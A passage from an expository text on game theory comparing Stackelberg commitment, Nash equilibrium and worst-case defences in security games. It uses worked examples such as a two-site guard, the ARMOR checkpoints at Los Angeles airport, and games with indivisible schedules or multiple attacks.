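The defender's guaranteed payoff is at most its payoff in any Nash equilibrium, which is at most its payoff from optimal commitment.

To prove the right-hand inequality, let x̂ be a worst-case plan. It loses at most W\* against any attack, including the mixed attack q^N. Since x^N is a best response to q^N,

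$$L(x^N,q^N)\ \le\ L(\hat x,q^N)\ \le\ W^*.$$

For the left-hand inequality, suppose the defender commits to x^N. Every attack that q^N uses is a best response to x^N, and the Nash loss is an average of the losses from those attacks, so at least one of them gives the defender a loss no greater than the Nash loss. An attacker who breaks ties in the defender's favour picks that attack or one that is even better for the defender. The defender's loss from committing to x^N is therefore at most the Nash loss, and the loss from the best commitment is no larger.

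von Stengel and Zamir (2010), in *Leadership games with convex strategy sets*, prove a version that does not depend on favourable tie-breaking. As a set, the payoffs that a committing player can end up with are at least as high as its Nash payoffs: the lowest is no lower than the lowest Nash payoff, and the highest no lower than the highest. They extend this to *correlated equilibria*, in which an outside party draws a pair of actions from a known distribution and tells each player only its own action, and neither player can gain by disobeying. Most of their conclusions fail with three or more players.

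The left-hand inequality also needs a defender who can randomize. In the original guard's game, a guard who commits to one site every night loses 6, while the Nash loss is 3.75. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in games without coincidences among the payoffs, if the defender's best commitment is a pure defence d, then d and the attacker's reply y form a Nash equilibrium. The attacker strictly prefers y at d, so it still prefers y if the defender shifts a little probability to another defence. If d were not the defender's best response to y, shifting slightly toward a better response would reduce the defender's loss, and d would not be the best commitment. So a defender can do better than in every Nash equilibrium of such a game only by randomizing.

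A player's payoff from commitment can be much larger than its Nash equilibrium payoff or the payoff it can guarantee. In the Traveler's Dilemma, two players each name a whole number from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower number, but if the numbers differ, the player who named the lower one gets 2 more and the other gets 2 less. Each player wants to undercut the other by 1, so the only Nash equilibrium is for both to say 2. Each then receives 2, which is also the most that either can guarantee. If one player instead commits to saying 100, 99 or 97 with equal probability, the other does best with 99, 98 or 97. If it picks 99, both receive 98⅓ on average. Leonardos and Melolidakis consider the commitment solution more acceptable than the Nash equilibrium, partly because people in experiments also name high numbers.

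Leonardos and Melolidakis use the same game to show that having more options can hurt a player in Nash equilibrium. A player who can only say 100 receives 97, because the opponent says 99. If the player can also say 99, the opponent says 98 and the player receives 96. By contrast, giving a player more options never reduces its guaranteed payoff or its payoff from commitment.

### One linear program for each attack

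In 2006, Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm published a method for finding the best mixed strategy to commit to. The defender considers each attack y in turn and looks for the best defence to which y is a best response:

$$\min_{x}\ \sum_d x(d)L(d,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d x(d)V(d,y)\ \ge\ \sum_d x(d)V(d,y')\ \text{ for all } y',$$

where the probabilities x(d) are non-negative and add up to 1. With y fixed, the loss and the constraints are linear in x, so this is a linear program. If no defence makes y a best response, the defender drops that attack. It then compares the remaining solutions and commits to the one with the smallest loss. The constraints allow ties, which is how strong tie-breaking enters the calculation.

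In Conitzer's two-by-two game, let p be the probability of Down. The attacker gets 1 − p from Left and p from Right.

- For Left, the defender maximizes its payoff of 1 − p subject to p ≤ 1/2. The best choice is p = 0, which gives it 1.
- For Right, it maximizes 3(1 − p) + 2p = 3 − p subject to p ≥ 1/2. The best choice is p = 1/2, which gives it 2.5.

The defender therefore commits to an equal mixture and gets 2.5, whereas its guaranteed payoff and its Nash payoff are both 1. The attacker's payoff falls from 1 in the Nash equilibrium to 0.5.

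The defender solves at most one program for each attack, and each takes polynomial time. This is consistent with the result that linear bilevel problems are NP-complete, because the follower in those problems chooses from a region described by inequalities, which can have far too many corners to check one by one. Here the attacker chooses from an explicit list of attacks. The method becomes impractical when the list of pure defences is very long, as in patrol problems with many guards and targets.

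Conitzer and Korzhyk, in *Commitment to Correlated Strategies*, merge the programs into one. Let z(d, y) be the probability that the defender plays d and recommends attack y to the attacker. The defender solves

$$\min_{z}\ \sum_{d,y} z(d,y)L(d,y)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_d z(d,y)\bigl[V(d,y)-V(d,y')\bigr]\ \ge\ 0\ \text{ for all } y,y',$$

where the z(d, y) are non-negative and add up to 1. The constraints make it worthwhile for the attacker to follow every recommendation.

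The merged program gives a short proof of von Stengel and Zamir's result that no correlated equilibrium gives the defender a loss below S\*. Every correlated equilibrium satisfies the program's constraints, so it is enough to show that any z satisfying them has a loss of at least S\*. When the recommendation is y, the defender's conditional probabilities under z satisfy the constraints of the separate program for y. The loss from z is therefore an average of losses that the separate programs allow, and S\* is the smallest of those losses.

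### An attack that costs the attacker something

Suppose that an attack on site A costs the attacker 4, perhaps because it needs more equipment, while an attack on B costs it nothing extra. The defender's losses are still 10(1 − x) and 6x. The attacker's payoffs are

$$V(x,A)=10(1-x)-4=6-10x,\qquad V(x,B)=6x.$$

A worst-case planner does not use the attacker's payoffs, so its plan is still x = 5/8. The attacker would then lose 0.25 by attacking A and gain 3.75 by attacking B, so it attacks B and the defender loses 3.75.

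A Stackelberg planner solves one program for each attack. For A, it minimizes 10(1 − x) subject to x ≤ 3/8, which gives a loss of 6.25. For B, it minimizes 6x subject to x ≥ 3/8, which gives a loss of 2.25. It therefore commits to x = 3/8 and expects an attack on B. The attacker is indifferent at exactly 3/8 but strictly prefers B if x is slightly larger. At x = 0.38, the defender loses 2.28.

The Nash defence is also x = 3/8, but the guard's loss is 3.75. If the attacker were certain to attack B, an uncommitted guard would stand at B every night, and the attacker would then do better at A. The attacker must therefore mix in equilibrium. It attacks A with probability 3/8, so the guard loses 3.75 at either site and has no reason to change its own mixture. The loss is 3/8 × 6.25 + 5/8 × 2.25 = 3.75.

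The cost changes the guard's probabilities but not the attacker's, because each player's mixture in a Nash equilibrium of this game makes the other player indifferent, and the guard's losses do not include the cost. The next table varies the cost. A negative cost represents a reward, such as publicity, that the attacker collects whether or not the site is guarded.

| Attacker's cost at A | Guard's time at A, Nash and Stackelberg | Nash loss | Loss with commitment | Loss if the attacker hits the other site |
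|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 7/8 | 3.75 | 1.25 | 5.25 |
| 0 | 5/8 | 3.75 | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 4 | 3/8 | 3.75 | 2.25 | 6.25 |
| 8 | 1/8 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 8.75 |

Raising the cost of attacking A does not help a guard who cannot commit until the cost reaches 10, when the attacker gives up on A. A guard who can commit gains whenever its ranking of the sites differs from the attacker's.

A guard who cannot commit also has little reason to use the Nash defence. Its expected loss is 3.75, and the worst-case plan guarantees a loss no higher than that whatever the attacker does. Leonardos and Melolidakis single out games like this, in which every Nash payoff equals the guaranteed payoff but commitment gives a higher one, and call the Nash equilibrium a questionable solution for them.

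### Why the Nash defence solves a zero-sum game

The guard's game is a case of a general rule. Suppose that the attacker's payoff is V(x, y) = L(x, y) − k(y), where the cost k(y) depends on the attack but not on the defence. For any mixed attack q,

$$V(x,q)=L(x,q)-\sum_y q(y)k(y).$$

The last term does not contain x. A defence that minimizes L against q therefore also minimizes V against q, and the defender has the same best responses as a player whose loss is V. The attacker's payoff is V in any case. The game consequently has the same Nash equilibria as the zero-sum game in which the defender loses V, and the defender's Nash strategies are the solutions of

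$$\min_{x}\ \max_{y}\ \bigl[L(x,y)-k(y)\bigr].$$

These are the attacker-minimax strategies mentioned earlier. For the guard, the larger of 6 − 10x and 6x is smallest at x = 3/8.

Commitment helps the defender because L = V + k, so the defender loses whatever the attacker gains plus whatever the attacker spends. At x = 3/8 the attacker gains 2.25 from either site. In the Nash equilibrium it attacks A 3/8 of the time and spends 1.5 on average, so the defender loses 2.25 + 1.5 = 3.75. A defender who commits can steer the attacker to B, where it spends nothing. The defender then loses only 2.25, and the attacker still gains 2.25.

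Subtracting the cost from the defender's loss therefore leaves the Nash equilibria unchanged, but it can change the best commitment. Pinot and colleagues did this in their game between a classifier and an attacker that incurs a cost for each input it moves. A defender who counts only errors has the same Nash equilibria as in their game, but it may prefer to commit to a different classifier, because it gains nothing when the attacker's cost rises. The rule also requires a cost that does not depend on the defence. A fine that the attacker pays only if the guard catches it depends on x, so the defender cannot remove it this way.

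In 1978, Moulin and Vial named a larger class of games *strategically zero-sum*. Korzhyk and colleagues give a test for membership, which requires that some positive multiple of the defender's payoff plus some positive multiple of the attacker's equal a term that depends only on the defence plus a term that depends only on the attack. With attacker costs, the two payoffs sum to −k(y), which depends only on the attack, so the game passes. The three-target game at the start fails because the defender gains different amounts from catching the attacker at different targets, while the attacker's stake is the same everywhere.

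Moulin and Vial showed that these are the games in which correlated play cannot improve on a *completely mixed* Nash equilibrium, one where both players use all their actions. In the guard's game with the cost of 4, an outside party who coordinates the players cannot bring the guard's loss below 3.75, because the attacker must still choose A 3/8 of the time.

Leonardos and Melolidakis prove that, in games without coincidences among the payoffs, a player in a completely mixed equilibrium can always do strictly better by committing, unless its equilibrium strategy is already a worst-case plan. In such an equilibrium, the attacker is indifferent among all its attacks. If those attacks all cause the defender the same loss, the defender's strategy guarantees the Nash loss. By the right-hand inequality no defence can guarantee less, so the strategy is a worst-case plan. Otherwise, some attack causes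 less than the Nash loss, and the defender can induce that attack by slightly adjusting its strategy.

### Games where commitment gains nothing

The three losses can be equal even if the game is not zero-sum. Leonardos and Melolidakis prove this for *weakly unilaterally competitive* games. In these games, a player who gains by changing only its own strategy never makes the other player better off, and if the change leaves its own payoff the same, the other player's payoff also stays the same. An attacker who switches from any attack to its best response either gains or keeps the same payoff, so the defender does no better than before. The best response is therefore also the most harmful attack, which is the sufficient condition given earlier for the worst-case and Stackelberg plans to coincide.

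The guard's game with a cost does not belong to this class. At x = 0.4, the attacker gains 2 and the defender loses 6 if the attack is on A, while the attacker gains 2.4 and the defender loses 2.4 if it is on B. Moving from A to B therefore helps both. Korzhyk and colleagues note that, in security games generally, both sides may be better off when an attacker leaves a well-guarded, sensitive target for an unguarded one of little value to the defender.

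Two games can have the same best responses, and so the same Nash equilibria, but different commitment solutions. Leonardos and Melolidakis construct such a pair, and the losses in the table above give another example. The Nash equilibria are the same whether the defender's loss is L or L − k, but only a defender whose loss is L gains by steering the attacker.

### The price of the gain

The Stackelberg plan protects less well than the worst-case plan if the defender has misjudged the attacker. At x = 3/8, an attack on A causes a loss of 6.25, compared with 3.75 under the worst-case plan. Even a small error can lead to that attack. If attacking A costs 3.9 instead of 4, the attacker gains 2.35 at A and 2.25 at B, so it attacks A. Even if the defender has the cost right, the attacker is indifferent between A and B and might choose A.

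This is typical of optimal commitments. Bulinski, White and Nguyen (2026), in *Pure or Unstable*, call a commitment *unstable* if the attacker has another best response that gives the defender a lower payoff. They prove that for payoffs drawn at random from a continuous distribution, with probability 1 the best commitment is unique and is either pure and stable or mixed and unstable. Zero-sum games are an exception, because all of the attacker's best responses give the defender the same payoff. Randomly drawn payoffs almost never contain coincidences, so Leonardos and Melolidakis's result on pure commitments also applies. Therefore, in almost all games, a defender who does better by committing than in any Nash equilibrium relies on the attacker to break a tie in the defender's favor.

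Bulinski and colleagues also bound how often the tie is harmless. If the defender's payoffs are drawn uniformly between −W and W, then for large W, the probability that the best commitment is mixed and the worse reply is worse for the defender by at most Δ is at most a constant times Δ/W. In the guard's game, the difference between the replies is 6.25 − 2.25 = 4. Payoffs in actual patrol games are not random, but the guard's game shows the same instability with ordinary numbers.

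The defender can gain some safety by moving away from the tie. The attacker prefers B to A by 16x − 6, so increasing this preference by one unit requires 1/16 more time at A and raises the defender's expected loss by 0.375. At x = 0.5, for example, the attacker prefers B by 2 and the defender loses 3. The attacker would still choose B if its true cost at A were anything above 2. Protection against an attacker with no cost requires x = 5/8, the worst-case plan.

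Starting from the worst-case plan, moving a small share s of the guard's time from A to B reduces the defender's loss by 6s if the attacker goes to B and increases it by 10s if the attacker goes to A. The move therefore lowers the defender's expected loss only if the defender thinks an attack on B is more than 62.5% likely. Committing to x = 3/8 moves a quarter of the guard's time, so it reduces the loss by 1.5 if the defender is right about the attacker and increases it by 2.5 if the defender is wrong. Small errors by the attacker can have the same effect as a wrong estimate of the attacker's costs.

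## Security games in which Stackelberg and Nash defences agree

When the attacker lost 4 by attacking A, the guard's best commitment and its Nash defence were both x = 3/8. Korzhyk and colleagues prove that the two defences agree in a large class of games that model patrols and checkpoints. In these games, a defender who cannot tell whether the attacker is watching can use the same defence in either case.

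### Targets, cover and schedules

Police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR for checkpoints on inbound roads in August 2007 and for dog teams in the terminals that November (Pita, Jain and colleagues, 2008, *Deployed ARMOR Protection*). The designers chose a Stackelberg model because attackers can observe the police over time before they act. Each United States air marshal must fly a tour that ends where it began.

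In a *security game*, the attacker picks one target from a list. The defender has resources, such as checkpoints or marshals, and assigns each to a *schedule*, a set of targets that one resource can cover. At the airport, a schedule is a single road or terminal. For many air marshals, it is an outbound and a return flight. A second resource on the same target adds no protection.

The defender and the attacker each have two payoffs for every target, one if it is covered and one if it is not. In an example from *Deployed Security Games for Patrol Planning* (Ordóñez, Tambe and colleagues, 2012), the defender gets 5 and the attacker −10 if the target is covered, and the defender gets −20 and the attacker 30 if it is not. If the defender covers the target with probability 0.5, the defender's expected payoff is −7.5 and the attacker's is 10. The attacker expects to gain from this target only if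 the probability of cover is below 3/4.

Let xᵢ be the probability that the defender covers target i. The defender's loss and the attacker's payoff from an attack on target i are

$$L(x,i)=b_i-g_ix_i,\qquad V(x,i)=v_i-h_ix_i.$$

Here bᵢ and vᵢ are the values without cover, gᵢ measures how much cover helps the defender, and hᵢ measures how much it hurts the attacker. Both gᵢ and hᵢ are assumed to be positive, which would not hold if the attacker wanted a clash with the police.

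The model also assumes that only the cover at the attacked target matters. If the attacker succeeds at Terminal 1, the defender loses the same amount whether its guards were at Terminal 2 or Terminal 3. The defender can therefore describe a mixed strategy by its cover probabilities alone. With 10 guards and 100 targets, there are about 17 trillion ways to post the guards but only 100 probabilities.

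If any guard can cover any target, the defender can cover the targets with any probabilities that add up to no more than the number of guards. For example, suppose two guards should cover three targets with probabilities 0.5, 0.75 and 0.75. The defender draws segments of these lengths end to end on a line of length 2 and picks a random point between 0 and 1. One guard goes to the target whose segment contains that point, and the other to the target whose segment contains the point one unit further along.

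Schedules restrict which coverage probabilities the defender can choose. If a single resource can cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 2 and 3, an equal mixture covers the three targets with probabilities 1/2, 1 and 1/2. No mixture covers targets 1 and 3 each more than half the time.

### Rescaling the attack

Subtracting the attacker's cost from the defender's loss does not work for a fine that the attacker pays only when the guard catches it. Suppose that attacks cost nothing, but an attacker caught at A pays a fine of 4. Its payoffs are then

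$$V(x,A)=10(1-x)-4x=10-14x,\qquad V(x,B)=6x.$$

Korzhyk and colleagues handle such cases by adjusting the attacker's probabilities. They compare the security game with a zero-sum game in which the attacker's payoffs are the same and the defender loses whatever the attacker gains. For a mixed attack q in the security game, they define a mixed attack q̄ in the zero-sum game by

$$\bar q_i=\frac{1}{s}\,q_i\,\frac{g_i}{h_i},\qquad s=\sum_j q_j\frac{g_j}{h_j}.$$

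The attack becomes more frequent at targets where cover matters more to the defender than to the attacker, and less frequent at the others. Dividing by s makes the probabilities add up to 1. For any two defences x and x′,

$$L(x,q)-L(x',q)=-\sum_i q_ig_i(x_i-x'_i)=s\,\bigl[V(x,\bar q)-V(x',\bar q)\bigr].$$

Since s is positive, the defender prefers x to x′ against q in the security game exactly when it prefers x to x′ against q̄ in the zero-sum game. A mixed attack is a best response exactly when every target it uses is a best response, and q and q̄ use the same targets. So (x, q) is a Nash equilibrium of the security game if and only if (x, q̄) is a Nash equilibrium of the zero-sum game.

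In the example with the fine, the guard plays x = 1/2 in both games, because an attack on either site then gains 3. The attacker hits A with probability 3/8 in the security game and 3/10 in the zero-sum game. The difference comes from the rescaling, which multiplies the probability at A by 10/14 and leaves the one at B unchanged, so the odds of an attack on A rather than B change from 3:5 to 3:7.

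In a finite zero-sum game, the defender's Nash strategies are the defences that minimize its largest loss, and its loss here is V. The defender's Nash strategies in the security game are therefore exactly the solutions of

$$V^*=\min_{x}\ \max_{i}\ V(x,i),$$

which are the attacker-minimax strategies. This holds whatever the schedules are. The defender's own losses do not appear in the formula. They affect how the attacker mixes in equilibrium, but not how the defender does.

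### Choosing among several equilibria

When a game has several Nash equilibria, the players may aim at different ones. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road are in equilibrium if both keep left or both keep right, but they crash if one keeps left and the other keeps right.

This can't happen in a security game, because its Nash equilibria are *interchangeable*, as in a zero-sum game, which means that any equilibrium strategy of one player forms an equilibrium with any equilibrium strategy of the other. Korzhyk and colleagues prove this by rescaling the attacks in two equilibria to get equilibria of a zero-sum game, swapping the defences there, and rescaling the attacks back.

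The attacker's payoff is V\* in every equilibrium, but the defender's can vary. In one of Korzhyk and colleagues' examples, a guard can cover one of two targets. The attacker gains 2 from attacking target 1 if it is unguarded and 1 if it is guarded. For target 2, the attacker gains 1 if it is unguarded and nothing if it is guarded. The defender gains 1 by catching the attacker at target 1, 2 at target 2, and nothing otherwise.

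The only Nash defence is to stay at target 1, which makes an attack on either target worth 1 to the attacker. If the attacker always attacks target 1, the defender gets 1. But the attacker can instead attack target 2 a third of the time, and the defender then gets only 2/3. Switching to target 2 wouldn't help the defender, because it would still get 2/3.

### When a Stackelberg plan is a Nash strategy

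Korzhyk and colleagues' Stackelberg result requires every subset of a schedule to also be a schedule for the same resource, so a resource that can cover several targets on one tour must be able to skip any of them. Under this condition, every Stackelberg plan with strong tie-breaking is an attacker-minimax strategy and therefore a Nash strategy.

Their proof shows how to improve any commitment that leaves the attacker with more than V\*:

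1. Let x be such a commitment, and let T be the set of targets that the attacker likes best under x.
2. Take an attacker-minimax strategy, under which no target is worth more than V\* to the attacker.
3. Reduce its cover at each target in T until an attack there is worth slightly more than V\*. The schedule condition makes this possible without changing the cover elsewhere.
4. The attacker still prefers the targets in T, since all the others are worth at most V\*.
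5. Each target in T was worth more to the attacker under x, so it now has more cover than under x. The defender therefore loses less wherever in T the attacker goes, and x was not a Stackelberg plan.

For example, suppose an attack on A costs the attacker 4 and the guard commits to x = 1/4. An attack on A is then worth 3.5 to the attacker and one on B is worth 1.5, so the attacker chooses A and the defender loses 7.5. The attacker-minimax strategy covers A with probability 0.375 and B with probability 0.625. If the guard lowers the cover at A to 0.37, keeps the cover at B the same and stays idle 0.5% of the time, an attack on A is worth 2.3 and one on B is worth 2.25. The attacker still chooses A, but the defender now loses only 6.3.

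Under the schedule condition, the attacker's payoff is V\* whether or not it can observe the defender's strategy. As in the guard's game, the defender gains from commitment only by getting the attacker to choose, among the targets between which it is indifferent, the one where an attack harms the defender least.

The converse of the theorem is false, because a Nash strategy need not be a Stackelberg plan. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with four targets and two guards, each of whom can cover any one target.

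| Target | Defender's payoff, covered / uncovered | Attacker's payoff, covered / uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 / 9 | 2 / 5 |
| 2 | −2 / −3 | 3 / 4 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |
| 4 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

The attacker gets 3 from target 2 even if a guard is always there, so V\* = 3. To hold the attacker to 3, the defender must always cover target 2 and cover target 1 at least two thirds of the time. Every defence that does so is a Nash strategy. If the cover at target 1 is exactly two thirds, the attacker is indifferent between targets 1 and 2, and under strong tie-breaking the defender gets 9⅔. With any more cover at target 1, the attacker strictly prefers target 2 and the defender gets −2. A defender who is unsure whether the attacker is watching should choose a Stackelberg plan, since an arbitrary Nash strategy may lose the advantage of commitment.

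The airport game satisfies the schedule condition because each schedule contains one target, and the only smaller schedule is to leave the resource idle. Korzhyk and colleagues say that port patrols satisfy it too. Air marshal schedules do not, because marshals must fly complete tours. A marshal could in principle fly one leg as an ordinary passenger, but would have to commit to not stopping a hijacking on that leg, and the attacker would have to believe it. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. The plans can differ when it fails, but they still agree in most of the random games of this kind that Korzhyk and colleagues tested.

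Colonel Blotto is a related game in which two players each divide a budget among several battlefields. In the lottery version, a player's chance of winning a battlefield is the player's share of the total spending there. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in the Lottery Colonel Blotto Game* (2024) gives necessary and sufficient conditions for the Stackelberg and Nash equilibria of this version to coincide. In one of its examples, the follower gains when the leader commits optimally. By contrast, commitment leaves the attacker's payoff unchanged in a security game that meets the schedule condition.

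### A unique defence

Korzhyk and colleagues prove a stronger result for a defender whose resources are identical and can each cover any single target, as at the Los Angeles airport. If no target gives the attacker exactly V\* when fully covered, the defender has only one attacker-minimax strategy, which is also its only Nash strategy and only Stackelberg strategy.

The defence follows from the attacker's payoffs. To keep an attack on target i from being worth more than V\*, the defender must cover that target with a probability of at least

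$$x_i^*=\frac{v_i-V^*}{h_i}\ \text{ if } v_i\ge V^*,\qquad x_i^*=0\ \text{ otherwise.}$$

V\* is the level at which these probabilities add up to the number of guards. If attacking A costs 4, the attacker gets 6 from attacking either A or B when it is uncovered. To hold the attacker's payoff to z, the guard must cover A with probability (6 − z)/10 and B with probability (6 − z)/6. These add up to 1 when z = 2.25, so V\* = 2.25 and the guard spends 3/8 of its time at A and 5/8 at B.

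The defence is unique because no cover is left over. If the required probabilities added up to less than the number of guards, the defender could cover every target slightly more and push the attacker's payoff below V\*, which is impossible by definition. This step requires every xᵢ\* to be below 1, which is why the condition on fully covered targets is needed. The four-target game violates that condition because target 2 already has full cover. Extra cover elsewhere therefore cannot reduce V\*, and the defender can use the remaining guard time as it likes.

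The attacker's Nash strategy is also unique if, in addition, no target is worth exactly V\* without cover. The attacker then hits each partly covered target with probability proportional to 1/gᵢ. For the guard's sites, these weights are 1/10 and 1/6, which again give probabilities of 3/8 and 5/8.

If an uncovered target is worth exactly V\* to the attacker, the attacker can add it to its mixture. Korzhyk and colleagues give an example with one guard and three targets. At targets 1 and 2, the attacker gains 3 without cover and 1 with it. At target 3, it gains 2 without cover and nothing with it. The defender loses 1 if the attacked target is uncovered and nothing if it is covered. The only Nash defence splits the guard's time equally between targets 1 and 2, which makes all three targets worth 2 to the attacker. The attacker's Nash strategies then include mixing equally over targets 1 and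 2 and mixing equally over all three.

### Whose payoff the defender minimizes

In these theorems, the Stackelberg plan agrees with the defence that minimizes the attacker's largest payoff. This defence does not necessarily minimize the defender's largest loss.

In the three-target game from the beginning, the attacker gains 1 at any uncovered target, and the defender gains 1, 2 or 3 by catching the attacker at target 1, 2 or 3. The attacker-minimax strategy covers the targets equally, so an attack on any of them is worth 2/3 to the attacker. Under strong tie-breaking the attacker chooses target 3, so the defender gets 1, although the strategy guarantees only 1/3.

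The worst-case plan gives the three targets cover of 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, so attacks on them are worth 5/11, 8/11 and 9/11 to the attacker. An attacker who sees this plan therefore also attacks target 3, and the defender gets the 6/11 that the plan guarantees.

If the attacker cannot watch the defender, its Nash strategy is to hit the targets with probabilities 6/11, 3/11 and 2/11, which are proportional to 1/gᵢ. These happen to be the same numbers as in the worst-case plan, and they give the defender an expected payoff of 6/11 whichever target it covers.

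| The attacker | Defender's payoff, equal cover | Defender's payoff, worst-case plan |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the defence, breaks ties in the defender's favour | 1 | 6/11 |
| Does not see the defence, plays its Nash strategy | 6/11 | 6/11 |
| Always goes to target 1 | 1/3 | 6/11 |

Equal cover is better only if the attacker watches and has the goals the defender assumes. As in the guard's game, a defender who cannot commit has little reason to use its Nash strategy. Korzhyk and colleagues aim to test whether a Stackelberg plan remains a sound choice when the attacker might not be watching. They do not argue that defenders should play Nash strategies when both sides move at once, and they say that some readers may doubt that defenders should.

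The defender can avoid relying on the tie by covering the targets with probabilities 0.34, 0.34 and 0.32. The attacker then strictly prefers target 3, and the defender gets 0.96. But if the attacker actually gains 1.1 from a successful attack on target 1, it expects 0.726 there and 0.68 at target 3, so it attacks target 1 and the defender gets 0.34.

Under the conditions of the uniqueness theorem, the Stackelberg plan depends only on the attacker's payoffs, while the worst-case plan always depends only on the defender's. The two plans can therefore differ greatly. Suppose the defender loses 1,000 instead of 10 from an unguarded attack on A, while the attacker still gains 6 − 10x at A and 6x at B. The Stackelberg plan is still x = 3/8, with an expected loss of 2.25 from an attack on B. If the attacker goes to A instead, the defender's expected loss is 625. The worst-case plan guards A 99.4%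 of the time, which limits the expected loss to just under 6.

### When all the defences coincide

In a zero-sum security game, V = L, so the attacker-minimax strategy is the worst-case plan and all the methods give the same answer, as in every finite zero-sum game.

The agreement extends to games in which the attacker's payoff V equals αL + k, where L is the defender's loss, α is positive, and α and k are the same for every target. The attacker then ranks all attacks as a zero-sum attacker would. In Ordóñez and colleagues' example, the defender's loss is 20 without cover and −5 with it, and the attacker gets 30 and −10, so α = 1.6 and k = −2. If every target had these payoffs, all the methods would agree, although the game would not be zero-sum.

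A single target always has such an α and k, because a straight line runs through any two points. The agreement requires the same α and k at every target. In the three-target game, k is 1 at every target, but α is 1 at target 1, 1/2 at target 2 and 1/3 at target 3, so the plans differ.

The plans can also coincide by accident. Suppose the guard's attacker pays a fine of 3 if caught at A and 5 if caught at B, and has no other costs. At x = 5/8, the expected fine is 15/8 at either site, so the attacker's payoffs at A and B remain equal. The attacker-minimax strategy is therefore still the worst-case plan, and the Stackelberg loss is still 3.75, even though α is 1.3 at A and 11/6 at B.

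When each guard can cover any one target, the attacker-minimax strategy minimizes the defender's worst-case loss if, under that strategy, the targets the attacker likes best all cause the defender the same loss and no other target causes a larger one. When the uniqueness theorem applies, the strategy spends all the guards' time on those targets, so any other defence must cover at least one of them less and has a larger worst-case loss.

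### Why the deployed games were not zero-sum

Korzhyk and colleagues report that no deployed security game was zero-sum. In ARMOR, the police and each type of attacker have separate rewards for every combination of checkpoint and attacked road. Pita and colleagues say that these rewards depend partly on the chance that a checkpoint catches the attacker and on the damage. The attacker types differ in capabilities, planning constraints and money.

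Korzhyk and colleagues also cite work by Keeney and by Rosoff and John on how to find out what defenders and attackers want. That work emphasizes that terrorist groups often differ in their objectives. If two groups rank the same targets differently, at most one ranking can match the damage to the defender, so a zero-sum model would be wrong for at least one group.

Setting the payoffs takes a lot of work. According to Ordóñez and colleagues, the recommended patrols will be unreasonable unless developers carefully calibrate the model to capture what security experts know. In a game that meets the uniqueness condition, only the estimates of the attacker's payoffs determine the plan. A mistake about the defender's losses changes the defender's expected loss but not where it sends its guards.

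The theorems assume a single type of attacker, whose payoffs the defender knows and who always plays a best response. ARMOR's model has several attacker types, but Korzhyk and colleagues do not analyse that case or attackers who make mistakes. Their uniqueness result for the airport therefore applies to a version of the game with one attacker type.

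## Security games in which Stackelberg and Nash defences disagree

The agreement between Stackelberg and Nash defences depends on guards being able to skip any target on their schedules and on the attacker hitting only one target. Korzhyk and colleagues give counterexamples for games where either condition fails. In such a game, the defender has to know whether the attacker can observe its strategy to choose the right defence.

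### Schedules that the guard cannot split

The four-target game in the previous section had two guards, each able to cover any one target. Suppose the payoffs are the same but there is only one guard, who must cover either targets 1 and 2 or targets 3 and 4. Let s be the probability that the guard covers targets 1 and 2.

| Attack on | Attacker's payoff | Defender's payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Target 1 | 5 − 3s | 9 + s |
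| Target 2 | 4 − s | −3 + s |

Targets 3 and 4 are never worth more than 1 to the attacker, so it ignores them.

The defender much prefers an attack on target 1. Raising s lowers the attacker's payoff from both targets, but the payoff from target 1 falls three times as fast, and above s = 1/2 the attacker switches to target 2. The Stackelberg plan is therefore s = 1/2, which gives the defender 9.5 under strong tie-breaking.

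An attacker who cannot see the defence does not respond to this restraint. It will hit target 1 or 2 in any case, so time spent at targets 3 and 4 is wasted, and the only Nash defence is s = 1. The attacker then hits target 2 and the defender gets −2. The worst-case plan is also s = 1, because the largest loss is always at target 2. The gap between the Stackelberg and Nash payoffs can be arbitrarily large. Adding 1,000 to both of the defender's payoffs at target 1 widens the gap from 11.5 to 1,011.5 without changing any of the plans.

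If the guard could skip target 1 on its tour, the theorem would apply again. The Stackelberg plan would give targets 1 and 2 the same coverage as in the two-guard game and would also be a Nash strategy. The Stackelberg and Nash payoffs would still differ, because in a Nash equilibrium the attacker always chooses target 2. If the attacker sometimes chose target 1, the guard would cover both targets all the time.

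### Two attacks at once

Korzhyk and colleagues also let the attacker hit several targets at once. The table shows three of their games, each with one guard who can cover any one target. Each cell lists the payoff when the target is covered, then the payoff when it is not.

| Game | Player | Target 1 | Target 2 | Target 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Defender | −10 / −11 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −3 |
| 1 | Attacker | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 | 0 / 2 |
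| 2 | Defender | 0 / −2 | −9 / −10 | 0 / −1 |
| 2 | Attacker | 5 / 6 | 2 / 4 | 1 / 3 |
| 3 | Defender | −11 / −12 | 0 / −3 | 0 / −7 |
| 3 | Attacker | 0 / 2 | 1 / 3 | 0 / 2 |

In Game 1, target 1 is sensitive, and a guard reduces the heavy damage from an attack there only from 11 to 10. Against two attacks, the Stackelberg plan covers the targets with probabilities (2/3, 1/6, 1/6). Every target is then worth 5/3 to the attacker, who breaks the tie by attacking targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 5. (A caption in the paper gives the cover as (1, 0, 0), with which the defender would lose 6.) The guard spends most of its time at target 1, where it reduces the damage from an attack least, because its visible presence there sends both attacks elsewhere.

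A guard whom the attacker can't see has no such effect. At least one of targets 2 and 3 is attacked with probability 1/2 or more, and a guard there saves 3 per attack, so it saves at least 1.5 on average. A guard at target 1 saves at most 1. The guard therefore never covers target 1, and the Nash cover is (0, 1/2, 1/2). The attacker always hits target 1 and splits its other attack equally between targets 2 and 3, and the defender loses 12.5.

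With only one attack, the Stackelberg and Nash covers in Game 1 are the same, because the attacker can make the guard willing to protect target 1 by hitting it with probability 3/5 and each of the other two targets with probability 1/5. With two attacks, the attacker would have to double these probabilities, which is impossible because target 1's would be 6/5. Korzhyk and colleagues turn this into a sufficient condition for agreement. If the schedules are divisible and a Stackelberg plan for one attack is also a Stackelberg plan for several, that plan is a Nash strategy against several attacks when the attacker's one-attack probabilities, multiplied by the number of attacks, are all at most 1. Three identical targets meet the condition for two attacks, since 1/3 becomes 2/3.

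The next table gives the plans against two attacks, with the defender's loss in brackets. For the worst-case plan this is the guaranteed limit.
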